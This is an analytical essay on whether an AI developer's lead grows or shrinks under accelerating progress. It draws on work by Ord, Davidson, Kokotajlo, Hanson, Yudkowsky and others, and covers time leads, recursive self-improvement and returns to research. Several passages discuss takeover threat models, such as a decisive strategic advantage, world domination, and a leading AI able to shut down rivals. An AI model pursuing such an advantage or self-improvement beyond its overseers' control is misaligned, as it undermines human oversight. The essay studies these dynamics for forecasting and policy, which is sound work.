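# How Leads Between AI Developers Grow or Shrink When Progress Accelerates

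## What a lead is and why acceleration might change it

The leader is the developer, country or bloc with the most capable AI, and the followers are those behind it. A lead is the gap between them, usually stated in months. If the lead is six months, for example, a follower would need six months to build what the leader has today. The size and duration of a lead affect which companies profit from AI, whether a leader can slow down for safety without being overtaken, and the balance of power between states.

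Suppose one AI developer is six months behind another when AI progress becomes ten times faster. The effect on the lead depends on who speeds up and when. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because much better chips go on sale to everyone, the follower needs only about eighteen days to do the six months of work that separated it from the leader. If the speed-up instead comes from AI that each developer has to build for itself, the leader speeds up first and works at ten times the follower's pace for the six months the follower needs to reach the same point. In that time, the leader does work that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but the difference in what the two AIs can do is far larger. Both cases assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is rarely true.

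### How AI capability grows

Developers train modern AI by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside a program, called a neural network, until the program does well on a huge set of examples and exercises. A developer can make a more capable AI by using more computing power ("compute"), which mostly means more or better chips. It can also find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, or gather more and better data.

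Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with four times as many chips as a rival and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Tom Davidson built on this idea in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, on how quickly AI might go from weak to human-level. Davidson estimated how much compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, if experts at the time had had two to five years to experiment with it. Later improvements in algorithms then count as if they were extra chips. Davidson acknowledged that the estimate is very uncertain. As Davidson explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the framework also assumes that capability rises continuously with training compute and with work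 on algorithms. If so, a small lead in inputs produces a small lead in capability, but people who expect sudden jumps would reject that assumption.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. It can be slow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the example of productivity in rich countries, which by one estimate grew about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, a doubling takes more than ninety years. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so the doublings get shorter. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, so such a curve can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

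The usual reason for expecting AI to grow this way is recursive self-improvement. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a skeptical essay, explains that once people build an AI slightly better than themselves at designing AI, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, and so on. Whether this loop speeds up or peters out depends on how fast the remaining improvements become harder to find.

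The most extreme kind of lead discussed is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for superiority, technological and otherwise, sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. Sotala argued that an AI might gain this advantage without being vastly better than its opponents at everything. If attack is easier than defense, a modest edge in one offensive skill, such as biological warfare, could be enough. A general measure of who is ahead, and by how much, may therefore be a poor guide to who could win a conflict.

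### What a race model is

Economists and game theorists study contests of this kind with race models. A race model specifies the rivals and the state of the race, meaning where each rival stands at a given moment. It also specifies how that state changes given what the rivals do, and the payoff each rival gets if it wins, if it loses, or if the winner's technology causes a disaster. Researchers can then work out how a rational rival would behave.

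*Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's work, discusses his simple model of a race between teams. Each team's capability combines raw ability and luck, and its safety precautions reduce its performance. The post points out that this description is incomplete. If precautions only reduced performance, no team would take any, even without competition, so the payoffs must also include the winner's interest in surviving after it wins.

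A second gap matters more for the two developers above. Many race models fix the lead at the start by assigning each team's capability at random, then analyze how much safety the teams trade away to win. That seems a fair simplification for studying corner-cutting, but these models can't be used to work out what happens to a six-month lead, because they have no rule by which a lead could grow or shrink.

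### The early dispute

People were arguing about that rule well before there was much of an AI race. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again on stage at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects both debates. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a "fast, local increase in capability". "Local" matters for leads because it means that one project's capability increases while the others make little or no progress.

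Yudkowsky based his case on the feedback loop in which an AI rewrites its own algorithms. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that such an AI should either run out of useful changes quickly or take off. He thought gradual improvement would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* then addressed the objection that, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should have left all the others far behind. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, received none of our ancestors' genetic improvements and fell further behind.

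From this Yudkowsky drew two extreme scenarios. In one, a few secretive projects build AIs so different from each other that an improvement to one is useless to the rest, and the leader's capability rises sharply late in the process. A rival seven days behind could then have far weaker technology than the leader, and the leader might be able to shut it down. In the other, many projects trade their improvements, those behind catch up using knowledge that is easy to get, and nobody's relative lead grows much. Yudkowsky leaned toward the first, mostly because he expected AI to gain a great deal by using its abilities to improve itself. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms, which made the second scenario harder to dismiss.

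Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014. According to Brundage's summary in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. The argument depends on a point Bostrom called the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* explains that smarter machines are better at making themselves smarter, so after the crossover each improvement helps produce the next.

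Bostrom thought that what happened to a lead would depend on how long the whole transition took. The first project would finish before the second began if the transition took days, while several projects would go through it at the same time if it took decades. For transitions of intermediate length, projects can overlap without being in a close race. If the transition takes a year and the leader is six months ahead, the two projects overlap, but if nine of the twelve months are spent reaching the crossover, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches it. Bostrom did take copying seriously, and argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that more openness could tighten the competition between developers.

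Hanson was not persuaded by the book. In a July 2014 reply, which Brundage quotes, Hanson described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". To pull away from everybody else, one project would have to improve all those modules faster than the rest of the world combined, which is also trying to improve them. Hanson expected growth to be fast but widely shared. A table in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists Hanson as expecting doubling times of weeks to months.

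Hanson later put the objection in terms of base rates. The discussion page *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes a piece in which Hanson called three things rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A runaway leader seems to need all three. A commenter there replied that the first two probably occur together, since an AI that could improve itself would also produce a sudden jump. That reply has some force, and it leaves Hanson's argument depending most on long-kept secrets being rare.

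Most people now meet the gradual view in the form that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and the slightly worse one will already transform the world. He counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by any historical standard.

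Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs what this implies for a lead. The runners-up have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they can defend themselves tolerably well. They also soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader has moved on by then.

Christiano's position was always conditional on how fast capabilities changed. In a comment under *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 post by Katja Grace, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes would give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but saw little reason to think AI exceptional otherwise. In Christiano's example, if AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano considered this unlikely, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff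 Speeds* still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The two camps disagreed more about whether to expect a sudden jump than about its consequences.

### Do leads compound or erode?

One intuition is that leads compound. Better AI does better AI research, so whoever is ahead improves faster and pulls further ahead. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the current version of this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only grow, and a small lead becomes insurmountable. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could decide the outcome. Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch to investors in which the AI developer Anthropic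 forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

The other intuition is that leads erode. The leader's discoveries soon get out through publication, products, departing staff or theft, and repeating a discovery takes fewer resources than making it. On this view, the leader does the exploring but the followers get much of the benefit, so the leader has to keep making discoveries to stay ahead.

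The first intuition might hold even if progress is as gradual as people who favor the second expect. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over. In his toy model, each project produces innovations and either publishes them for everyone to use or hoards them. The project with the largest hoard is then ahead of every other project. This directly answers Hanson, because the leader is ahead even though it produces far less than the others combined.

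Kokotajlo likens a six-month lead at the new pace to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years.

Kokotajlo's more important assumption was that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent as research sped up, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. He said he was not very confident about this. Today, a follower that needs three months to steal and absorb a secret gets something three months old. If research runs ten times faster and the theft takes just as long, the secret will be two and a half years out of date, measured at today's pace of research, by the time the follower can use it. If AI speeds up the copying as much as the research, the follower loses nothing from the acceleration.

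## When a lead in time stays fixed while the capability gap grows

When progress accelerates, an AI developer can stay six months ahead of a rival for years while its AI goes from slightly better than the rival's to many times better. Its lead has stayed the same if measured in time but has grown if measured in capability, and some well-known arguments about acceleration have gone wrong by switching between these two meanings.

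### Three measures of a lead

Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, defined three ways to compare two growing quantities. Sicherl was thinking of wages and incomes, but the definitions work just as well for AI capability:

- The absolute difference is the leader's capability minus the follower's at one moment.
- The ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at one moment.
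- The time lead is the time that passes between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching the same level.

On a graph with time along the bottom, the difference and the ratio are vertical comparisons of the two curves, while the time lead is the horizontal distance between them. In Sicherl's wage data, men earned 37% more than women in 1976. Men had reached the women's 1976 wage in 1969, so their time lead was seven years.

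If both sides grow at constant percentage rates, the time lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, divided by the continuous growth rate. A follower with half the leader's capability is about seven years behind if capability grows 10% a year, but only one year behind if it doubles every year.

A lead in time also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. In a hypothetical case that Sicherl graphed, men had earned the women's current wage 12 years earlier, but women would need only 10 more years to reach the men's current wage, because their wages were growing faster than the men's had. A leader who wants to know how soon the follower will reach its current level needs the forward figure, which, unlike the backward one, is always partly a forecast.

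A big advantage of measuring a lead in time is that it doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the problem of scales with Elo, the rating system for chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player with twice the strength has two-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so exponentially in strength. If one program stays twice as strong as another while both improve, the difference in their strengths grows but the difference in their Elo ratings stays constant. A claim that a capability gap is growing therefore has to specify the scale. But the date when a program first beats the world champion is the same on either scale, so the time lead is the same too.

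### Why the follower retraces the leader's path

Suppose that a developer's speed of progress depends only on the capability it already has. Writing x for capability and x′ for the speed at which it rises, this is

x′ = h(x)

where h is some rule that turns a level of capability into a speed. If better AI helps with research, h rises with x. If the easy discoveries run out, h may fall.

Ord uses this general law to work out how long a climb takes. The time to get from level a to level b is the integral of 1/h(x) from a to b, which adds up the size of each tiny step divided by the speed at that level. This time doesn't depend on when the climb happens or who makes it. If the leader took six months to get from the follower's present level to the leader's present level, the follower will also take six months, and by then the leader will have made another six months of progress.

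The follower's capability is therefore always what the leader's was six months earlier, so the time lead never changes. This holds whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, as long as both developers have the same h. AI improves in steps, with each model helping to build the next, but the time lead still stays the same if each step takes both developers equally long.

The dominance doctrine, the view that a small lead in automated AI research becomes insurmountable, starts from a premise very close to this one. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the pace of AI progress would come to depend solely on how good the best available AI systems are at AI research. If "best available" means the best systems each developer has, each developer's progress follows x′ = h(x). The capability gap could then grow faster and faster, as the doctrine holds, but the follower would still reach the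 leader's current capability in six months unless something stopped it. To conclude that the lead is insurmountable, the doctrine needs a further claim about what the leader can do with the gap while it lasts.

### How the same six months can mean more and more

When the time lead is fixed at six months, the difference in capability is whatever the leader has gained in the past six months, and the ratio is how many times the leader has multiplied its capability over that period. So the difference grows whenever the leader's absolute rate of progress rises, but the ratio grows only if its percentage growth rate rises.

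If capability grows exponentially and doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead always has twice the follower's capability. If the leader starts at 2 units and the follower at 1, the difference is 1 unit. Three years later they are at 128 and 64 units, and the difference is 64.

Under hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth, the ratio increases too. The simplest hyperbolic curve is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. On this curve x′ = x², so doubling capability quadruples the speed. Suppose T is 36 months away for the leader. The follower is on the same curve six months later, so its T is 42 months away. The table sets the leader's starting capability at 1.

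| Month | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.17 | 6 months |
| 24 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 33 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3 | 6 months |
| 35 | 36.0 | 5.1 | 30.9 | 7 | 6 months |

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows slowly for two years. It then rises from 1.5 to 7 in eleven months, and it increases without limit as month 36 approaches. The follower always takes the same amount of time to reach the leader's current capability, even though the ratio alone would suggest that the leader was pulling away.

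The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise without limit if the percentage growth rate did, even if capability never reached infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks such growth is more likely than hyperbolic growth, because AI can't build its successor instantly.

In practice the growth rate would stop rising at some point. Ord finds it plausible that progress would go from an exponential at the pace of human researchers, through a period of rising growth rates, to a much faster exponential at the pace of machines, and then flatten at some ceiling. If a follower went through the same stages six months later, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise, hold steady and then fall. If capability doubles once a year in the human phase, a six-month lead is a ratio of about 1.4. If it doubles once a month in the machine phase, the same lead is a ratio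 of 64. At the ceiling the ratio returns to 1, because the leader stops improving and the follower reaches the same level six months later.

### A larger economy as an earlier starter

The same curve appears in an argument about countries in Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson notes that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. The US economy is about eight times the size of the UK's, and that ratio will hold if both grow at the same rate. Eight is three doublings, so the UK is 90 years behind in total output.

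Davidson then asks what would happen if growth became superexponential once AI could do all cognitive and physical work, and draws each country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Each country appears to have a curve of its own. But dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by kY₀ turns it into

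Y(t) = (1/k) / (T − t), with T = 1/(kY₀)

which, apart from the constant 1/k, is the curve in the table. All that differs between countries is T, the time until output shoots up to infinity. A country with eight times the output has an eighth as long to wait. The larger economy is simply further along a curve that the smaller one will also follow, so starting larger is the same as starting earlier.

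Suppose T is 40 years for the larger economy and 320 years for one an eighth of its size. The smaller economy stays 280 years behind, but the ratio of their sizes grows from 8 at the start to 15 after 20 years and 29 after 30, and becomes enormous as year 40 approaches. Both countries in Davidson's graph grow by the same rule, although it looks as if the larger one grows by a better rule.

The UK's 280-year lag behind the US is implausibly large because this version of the model lets a country grow only out of its own output. Forethought drops that assumption later in the piece, where countries that trade grow together as a bloc and those behind can copy technology that others worked hard to develop. A country's growth then depends on more than its own size, so its time lead need not stay fixed.

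### When something speeds up everybody

The law x′ = h(x) also leaves out anything that speeds up both developers at once, such as cheaper chips, published research, or an AI research assistant that anybody can rent. One can add this with a factor A that changes over time:

x′ = A(t) h(x)

A is 1 at today's pace and 10 if everybody works ten times as fast at any given level of capability.

As before, the work that separates the developers is the integral of 1/h(x) from the follower's level to the leader's. If the lead is six months today, this is six months of work at today's pace. The amount of work stays the same because both developers do A days' worth each day, but the time the follower needs to do it changes. If A is steady, the time lead is the amount of work divided by A, so a tenfold speed-up for everybody turns six months into about 18 days.

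The acceleration does not shrink the capability gap. The two developers go through the same sequence of positions as they would have without it, only faster. If growth is exponential and the leader was twice as capable as the follower, it remains twice as capable. Sicherl made the same point about wages. If both groups' wages grow faster and the ratio between them stays the same, the group behind needs fewer years to reach what the other group earns now.

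The shorter time lead still matters a great deal. A leader that had planned to spend its six months on safety research would have 18 days before the follower caught up. The leader might not see this in past data. On the day of a sudden tenfold acceleration, the follower is where the leader was six months ago, so the backward-looking lead is still six months, but the forward-looking lead has fallen to 18 days.

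If the acceleration is gradual and the follower can expect it, the lead starts to shrink early. Suppose A rises smoothly from 1 to 10 over 18 months. A follower with six months of work to do on the first day finishes in about four and a half months, because it does the later work faster. Halfway through the 18 months, the lead is down to about seven weeks.

The effect of automated research on a lead therefore depends on whether the acceleration is part of h or A. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of AI taking over all AI research, assuming that the measured returns to research hold up and no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If each developer has to build the AI that does its research,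 the acceleration is part of h and the time lead stays the same. If the follower can rent AI researchers as good as the leader's, the acceleration is part of A and the time lead shrinks.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the two kinds of acceleration in a similar way. Its equation multiplies a baseline research productivity, which can change over time for outside reasons, by terms that depend on the developer's own capability. A higher baseline speeds up progress without changing whether each improvement helps produce a larger one. We can't tell which kind of acceleration is under way from the speed of progress alone, so a fast year in AI is weak evidence about what will happen to leads.

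### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo's 2019 toy model of published and hoarded innovations has this difficulty. Kokotajlo reasoned that the project with the largest hoard would produce new innovations to hoard slightly faster than the second-best project, so the gap between them would grow. Adding self-improvement to the model would make the gap grow even faster. This seemed to imply that a lead of months or years would last, or even lengthen, throughout the takeoff.

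Kokotajlo (2021), *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage), later retracted the argument because it treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to be the same number of years ahead.

Kokotajlo's review explains this with two identical cars that enter a highway on-ramp three seconds apart. Both accelerate, so the distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach the highway. The same happens when AI projects share nothing and each progresses in proportion to the ideas it has. The leader adds ideas faster than the follower, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed.

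Kokotajlo then considered a leader that comes up with only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. This is like a wind that blows equally on both cars and supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them falls sharply.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower has 1,000 and gains 100 a month. The leader is 600 ideas, or six months, ahead. Over the next two years, the pace rises tenfold. Each project gains 9,000 ideas from public discoveries. The follower adds 1,000 of its own, and the leader adds 1,150 because it has more to work with. The leader now has 11,750 ideas and the follower 11,000. The gap has grown from 600 ideas to 750, but the follower now gains about 1,000 a month, so the time lead has shrunk to about three weeks. The ratio of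 the leader's ideas to the follower's has fallen from 1.6 to 1.07.

The ratio falls here because public ideas add the same amount to both projects, so the leader's private ideas become a smaller share of its total. A factor that multiplies both speeds, like A in the equation above, shortens the time lead but doesn't change the ratio if growth is exponential. So two accelerations that look identical in calendar time can leave a leader with very different advantages in capability. Of the things AI developers share today, published research seems more like an equal addition to each project, and cheaper chips seem more like a multiplier.

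The wind has most of its effect in this model because the model treats all ideas as equally valuable. If the leader's best AI depends on a few hoarded ideas that nobody else has found, the follower might collect thousands of public ones and still be unable to build it. This is a serious limitation, since the point of hoarding is presumably to keep the ideas that matter most. A commenter on the review asked whether the model still holds if later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. Kokotajlo thought it probably did. He is right at least for the two cars, because harder ideas only change the shape of h, and the follower meets the same difficulties at the same levels.

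The retraction made Kokotajlo's original conclusion less likely but did not refute it. The review concludes that leads "shorten automatically as general progress speeds up", so a leader that makes only a small part of that progress would need other strong advantages. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and admitted that the model was "a bit janky" on this point. If power does depend on the lead in ideas, the shrinking time lead is less reassuring than it looks, because the lead in ideas never stopped growing in the model.

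### What can change a time lead

In all these cases, a time lead changes only if the follower takes more or less time than the leader did to cover the same stretch of capability. If the leader took six months, the lead shrinks by two months when the follower takes four and grows by two months when the follower takes eight.

Suppose the leader doubles its capability every six months, the follower does so every five, and the leader is one doubling ahead. The follower will reach the leader's present level in five months, so it is five months behind. This lag shrinks by a month with each further doubling, so the follower needs 30 months to catch up, not five. Sicherl calculates the catch-up time separately from the time lead, by dividing the logarithm of the ratio between the two capability levels by the difference between the two growth rates. If the growth rates are equal, the follower never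 catches up, however short the time lead.

A follower can pass a level faster than the leader did for several reasons:

- Chips, tools or public knowledge may have improved since the leader was there. This is the shared acceleration again, seen from the follower's side.
- The follower may have more computing power, money or talent than the leader had at that level, or may make more effort.
- The follower may steal, buy or imitate what the leader worked out, and can skip the leader's dead ends. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, having paid for none of the research in between.
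- A new way of building AI may offer a shorter route, so that the follower doesn't have to retrace the leader's path at all.

The leader can also shorten its own lead by slowing down. If it pauses for three months at some capability level and the follower later passes that level without pausing, the lead falls by three months.

Other causes make the follower slower. The leader may buy up chips the follower needs, hire the best researchers, or keep secret the kinds of discoveries that were public when the leader used them. Kokotajlo's review adds that large companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market, and that a product with more users can bring in more data. In each case, the follower faces obstacles at a given capability level that the leader did not face at that level.

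The follower may also be worse at turning its AI into further progress. In Burtsev's simulation of three laboratories that share little with each other, the leading one gets more research benefit from each improvement in its AI than the other two, and their capabilities gradually diverge. Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, but if real developers differ in this way, a follower that reaches the leader's old level will advance from there more slowly than the leader did, even with the same chips and the same published research.

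## AI that improves AI: what self-improvement does to a head start

The capability gap that a six-month lead produces depends on h, the function that gives a developer's speed of progress at each level of capability. When AI does the research, the shape of h depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### One turn of the loop

The loop works through software, meaning everything in an AI system except the chips: the training methods, the data and the tools around the model. When AIs that do research make the software more efficient, the same chips can run more of these AIs to look for the next improvement.

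Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

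If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. Growth is exponential in the borderline case, where the number of papers required exactly doubles each time.

The returns to software research, r, put this into one number: how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Let A now stand for the level of a developer's software and E for all the research effort that has gone into it. In suitable units, the definition of r gives

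A = E^r

If the chips are fixed and twice as many researchers do twice as much work, research effort accumulates in proportion to A:

E′ = cA

where c is a constant. A grows r times as fast as E in percentage terms, so

A′/A = r × E′/E = r × cA / A^(1/r) = rc × A^(1 − 1/r)

The numerator, A, is the size of the workforce. The denominator, A^(1/r), is the research already done, and the more of it there is, the more work it takes to add another 1%. As A grows, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

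The table starts every case with a first doubling of one month, as Eth and Davidson do.

| r | Successive doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 120 days |
| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 85 days |

With r at 1.2, all the doublings would fit into about nine months, and with r at 2, into about three and a half months. Even the slowing case is fast at first, with a 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which partly came from better chips and bigger budgets.

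The threshold is higher if researchers duplicate each other's work. For example, if output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, r must exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

### How large r is

One can estimate r today by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Most of the figures Eth and Davidson use come from the research group Epoch, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide an efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. They advise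 treating that last figure with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates for two kinds of gains that efficiency figures miss: better fine-tuning after the main training run, and abilities that earlier AI didn't have at all. Including each might double r, so their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

The second adjustment lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. Software improved during years when researchers had more and more chips to run experiments on, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the historical figures may have come from the added compute. Researchers may also have picked the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, which they could not do if the scale stayed fixed.

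That range is too wide to settle whether progress would accelerate. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take more than two and a half years at r = 0.5 and less than three months at r = 2. The upward adjustments are also judgments rather than measurements. In addition, the image recognition data cover the compute needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

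Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Similarly, humans were the first animals smart enough to do science, but they are presumably not the smartest thing possible.

### How long one turn takes

The equation for A models improvement as continuous, with each discovery immediately making every AI researcher better. In practice, somebody has to test the discovery and often train a new model before it helps with research. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

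If every round of self-improvement takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however fast the gains grow. A true singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Rounds lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would allow this, because they add up to one year. But rounds lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit even though each round is shorter than the last and their lengths approach zero. If infinitely many rounds fit, adding the same small amount in each is enough for a singularity.

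Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software wrapped around it in seconds, but those gains would probably run out soon if the model inside stayed the same. Eth and Davidson had suggested that slow training would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use software gains to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can make the next training run three times shorter and the model ten times larger. Ord agrees that training times could fall this way for a while but expects them to reach a minimum.

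The generation time determines how many turns of the self-improvement loop a developer's lead equals. A six-month lead is two turns if each takes three months, and 13 turns if each takes two weeks. If a turn can't take less than two weeks and each one improves capability by 10%, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at about 3.5. The ratio keeps growing only if the gain per turn keeps growing.

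Ord also warns that nobody can tell from returns measured over a limited period whether an explosion is coming, because later returns can always make up for or undo earlier ones. An r above 1 in today's data is evidence for acceleration, but weak evidence about how far it would go.

Burtsev includes the delay in his equation, along with a gain and a hardening term, to work out when a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one later. The gain is how much a small rise in capability increases later research productivity, after subtracting what is lost when AI-generated ideas fail review or never reach the next model. Hardening is how much the same rise reduces productivity because the remaining problems are harder. Burtsev divides the gain by the hardening to get a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if the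 number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

In the simple loop with fixed chips, the gain is 1 on a logarithmic scale and the hardening is 1/r, so the reproduction number is r. But if half the potential gain is lost before it reaches the next model, the reproduction number is half of r. An r of 1.5, which would otherwise produce explosive growth, would then give a reproduction number of 0.75, and progress would slow down. None of the historical estimates of r measures this loss.

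The delay limits how fast an advantage can grow, though it does not affect which side of the threshold a developer is on. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, a small gap on Burtsev's logarithmic scale can double at most once every six months, no matter how many chips the leader adds.

In Burtsev's simulations, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback. As he raises the gain, that falls to 12 years, 2.7 years, and finally about five and a half months. A six-month lead is less than 1% of the 72-year period but longer than the shortest one, so in that last case the leader would have superintelligence before the follower had human-level AI. These gains are illustrative too, and we don't yet have the data to tell which is closest to reality.

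In another of his scenarios, three developers each have a reproduction number below the threshold of 1, but they share improvements so freely that the group's number is above 1. They get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. Progress can therefore accelerate because of a feedback loop across several developers, and in that case the acceleration is not a sign that the leader is about to pull away.

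### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has tried to put dates on AI self-improvement. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI takes over a developer's coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Faster coding helps less and less because chips for running experiments are limited, so the speed of the last stage depends mainly on how quickly research taste improves.

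With the median values that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, better taste alone was not enough for acceleration. Each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, roughly what an r of 0.8 would give. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growing chip supplies also made the simulated takeoffs faster than one would expect from these figures. After allowing for factors the model left out, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

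The evaluation organization METR criticized the model for depending too much on one assumption, how a trend in AI's coding ability bends. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that assumption could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to a different trend, how much AI speeds up programmers. They also included the time it takes to train a model before its improvements count, which they had previously left out, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

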